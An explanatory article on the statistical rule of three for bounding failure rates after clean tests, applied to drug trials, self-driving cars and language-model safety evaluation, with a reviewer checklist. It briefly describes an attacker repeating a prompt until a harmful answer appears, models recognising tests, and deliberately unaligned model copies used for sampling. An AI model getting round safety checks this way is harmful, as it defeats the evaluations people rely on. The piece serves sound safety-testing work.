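If a chatbot answers 300 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate is probably low but need not be zero. Let p be the true rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

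p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.01% |

So 300 trials without a failure support only the claim that the risk is below about 1%, and claiming that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials. The approximation is poor for very small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. The smallest of the insulin trials described earlier had six participants. Even if none of them had suffered severe low blood sugar, the true risk could have been as high as 39%.

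The rule also applies to a filter's miss rate if the trials are harmful cases. For example, Gaussian probing caught all 18 illegal add-ons for one image model and all 74 for another, which is consistent with miss rates of up to about 15% and 4%, respectively.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies the rule to some side effects that people report only after a drug is on sale. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the side effect, its frequency is recorded as up to one in 1,000, which may make it look more common than it is.

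A test with one failure can still bound the risk. The bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim that the risk is at most one in 10,000 would need about 47,000 trials.

Repeated testing can make the bound misleading. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a builder tests 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the builder reported only that version, 1% would look like the worst plausible failure rate, even though every version actually fails at that rate.

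### Miles without a death

The classic application is to self-driving cars. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the paper's answer of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

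That distance would support only the claim that the cars are no deadlier than average traffic. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, and estimating a lower rate that precisely would take even more miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the claim that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

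A larger fleet covers the required distance sooner but does not reduce it. If the company replaces the software halfway through, the earlier miles are evidence about the old software.

### Clean trials of a language model

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to sample both prompts and answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

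Repeating a prompt reveals failures that a single trial misses, but 30,000 harmless answers to one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures in a large service. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day, 30,000 trials without a failure are consistent with up to 100,000 failures a day.

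The trials should resemble real use. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. These conversations cover what people really ask, and the new model is less likely to recognise them as tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

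However, the rule of three still applies to replayed conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution when failures are rare enough. Old conversations may also miss new uses that people find for a more capable model.

### What breaks the rule

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same population as real use, and that the tester recognises every failure. Each assumption can fail:

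- **Dependent trials.** Suppose 30,000 test prompts consist of 300 requests, each worded in 100 ways. If all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Since rewording can change the risk, the right figure probably lies somewhere between the two. Hourly doses given to the same patient raise the same problem.
- **A changed population.** Feng and colleagues added a one-class score to their classifier and again set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. When they translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combination flagged 98.4% of them. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the score reduced this to 7.6%. The fix was cheap, but only because the researchers knew which population was missing.
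- **An adversary.** Random trials measure how often ordinary use causes a failure, whereas an attacker looks for the prompts most likely to cause one and can share them. Persistence may be enough. If a prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, asking it 3,000 times succeeds with a probability of about 95%.
- **Failures that the tester cannot recognise.** If the tester notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If nobody knows what share the tester notices, there is no bound. A drug trial that follows patients for a week cannot rule out harm that appears after a month, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long.

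### Extrapolate from near-failures

A clean test records only that no failure happened, not how close the system came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used near-failures to predict the worst cases in a larger set of prompts. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer.
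2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share 1/N, where N is the number of prompts expected in use.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend continues, it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then 10⁻² (1%) for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ (10%) for the riskiest of 100,000.

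Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A tenfold safety margin would therefore not be enough.

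Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. That probability leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method predicted whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success, and it was right 75% of the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts users send, that users do not adapt to the model, and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues forecast for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion messages would extend the line to a set a million times the size.

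In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in the dataset. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. One reason may be that Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance from the same instruction, while real prompts are more varied.

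Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons a forecast can be too low. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the test data, or a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use will include about 100. No method can forecast the risk from those prompts if the common ones carry little information about it.

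One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. The training included a rule to stop it from raising the risk. Without that rule, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

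Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If the original model would give a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

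The method's main weakness, described in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. The method also deliberately produces harmful outputs, so a tester without legal authorisation cannot use it to test for CSAM.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who reads "no failures in testing" should ask the builder for:

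- the number of independent trials, counting distinct prompts or patients as well as outputs, and the upper bound that follows from it;
- that bound multiplied by the expected daily use, to show how many failures a day the test cannot rule out;
- how the builder chose the trials, and which users, languages or patients they leave out;
- the results for every version tested, and confirmation that the final version faced new cases;
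- evidence that the testers would recognise a failure, for example the share they found of known failures that someone had mixed in with the other outputs, where this is lawful;
- the filter's threshold, its false-alarm rate on harmless data from new sources, and the number of flags that staff will have to review each day;
- the miss rate for each kind of harm and the number of harmful cases behind it, or, if there are none, a clearly labelled substitute such as a stand-in task or a range estimated from unlabelled records;
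- a separate test by people who are trying to cause a failure;
- for any forecast, the highest scores, how far the line extends beyond them, and how earlier forecasts compared with what happened in use.

If the builder cannot say how many independent trials were run or show that testers would recognise a failure, the reviewer should not accept any numerical claim about the failure rate. The builder could still release the system to a small group, with a person checking each output before it can do harm, and use the records of those checks to support a later claim.
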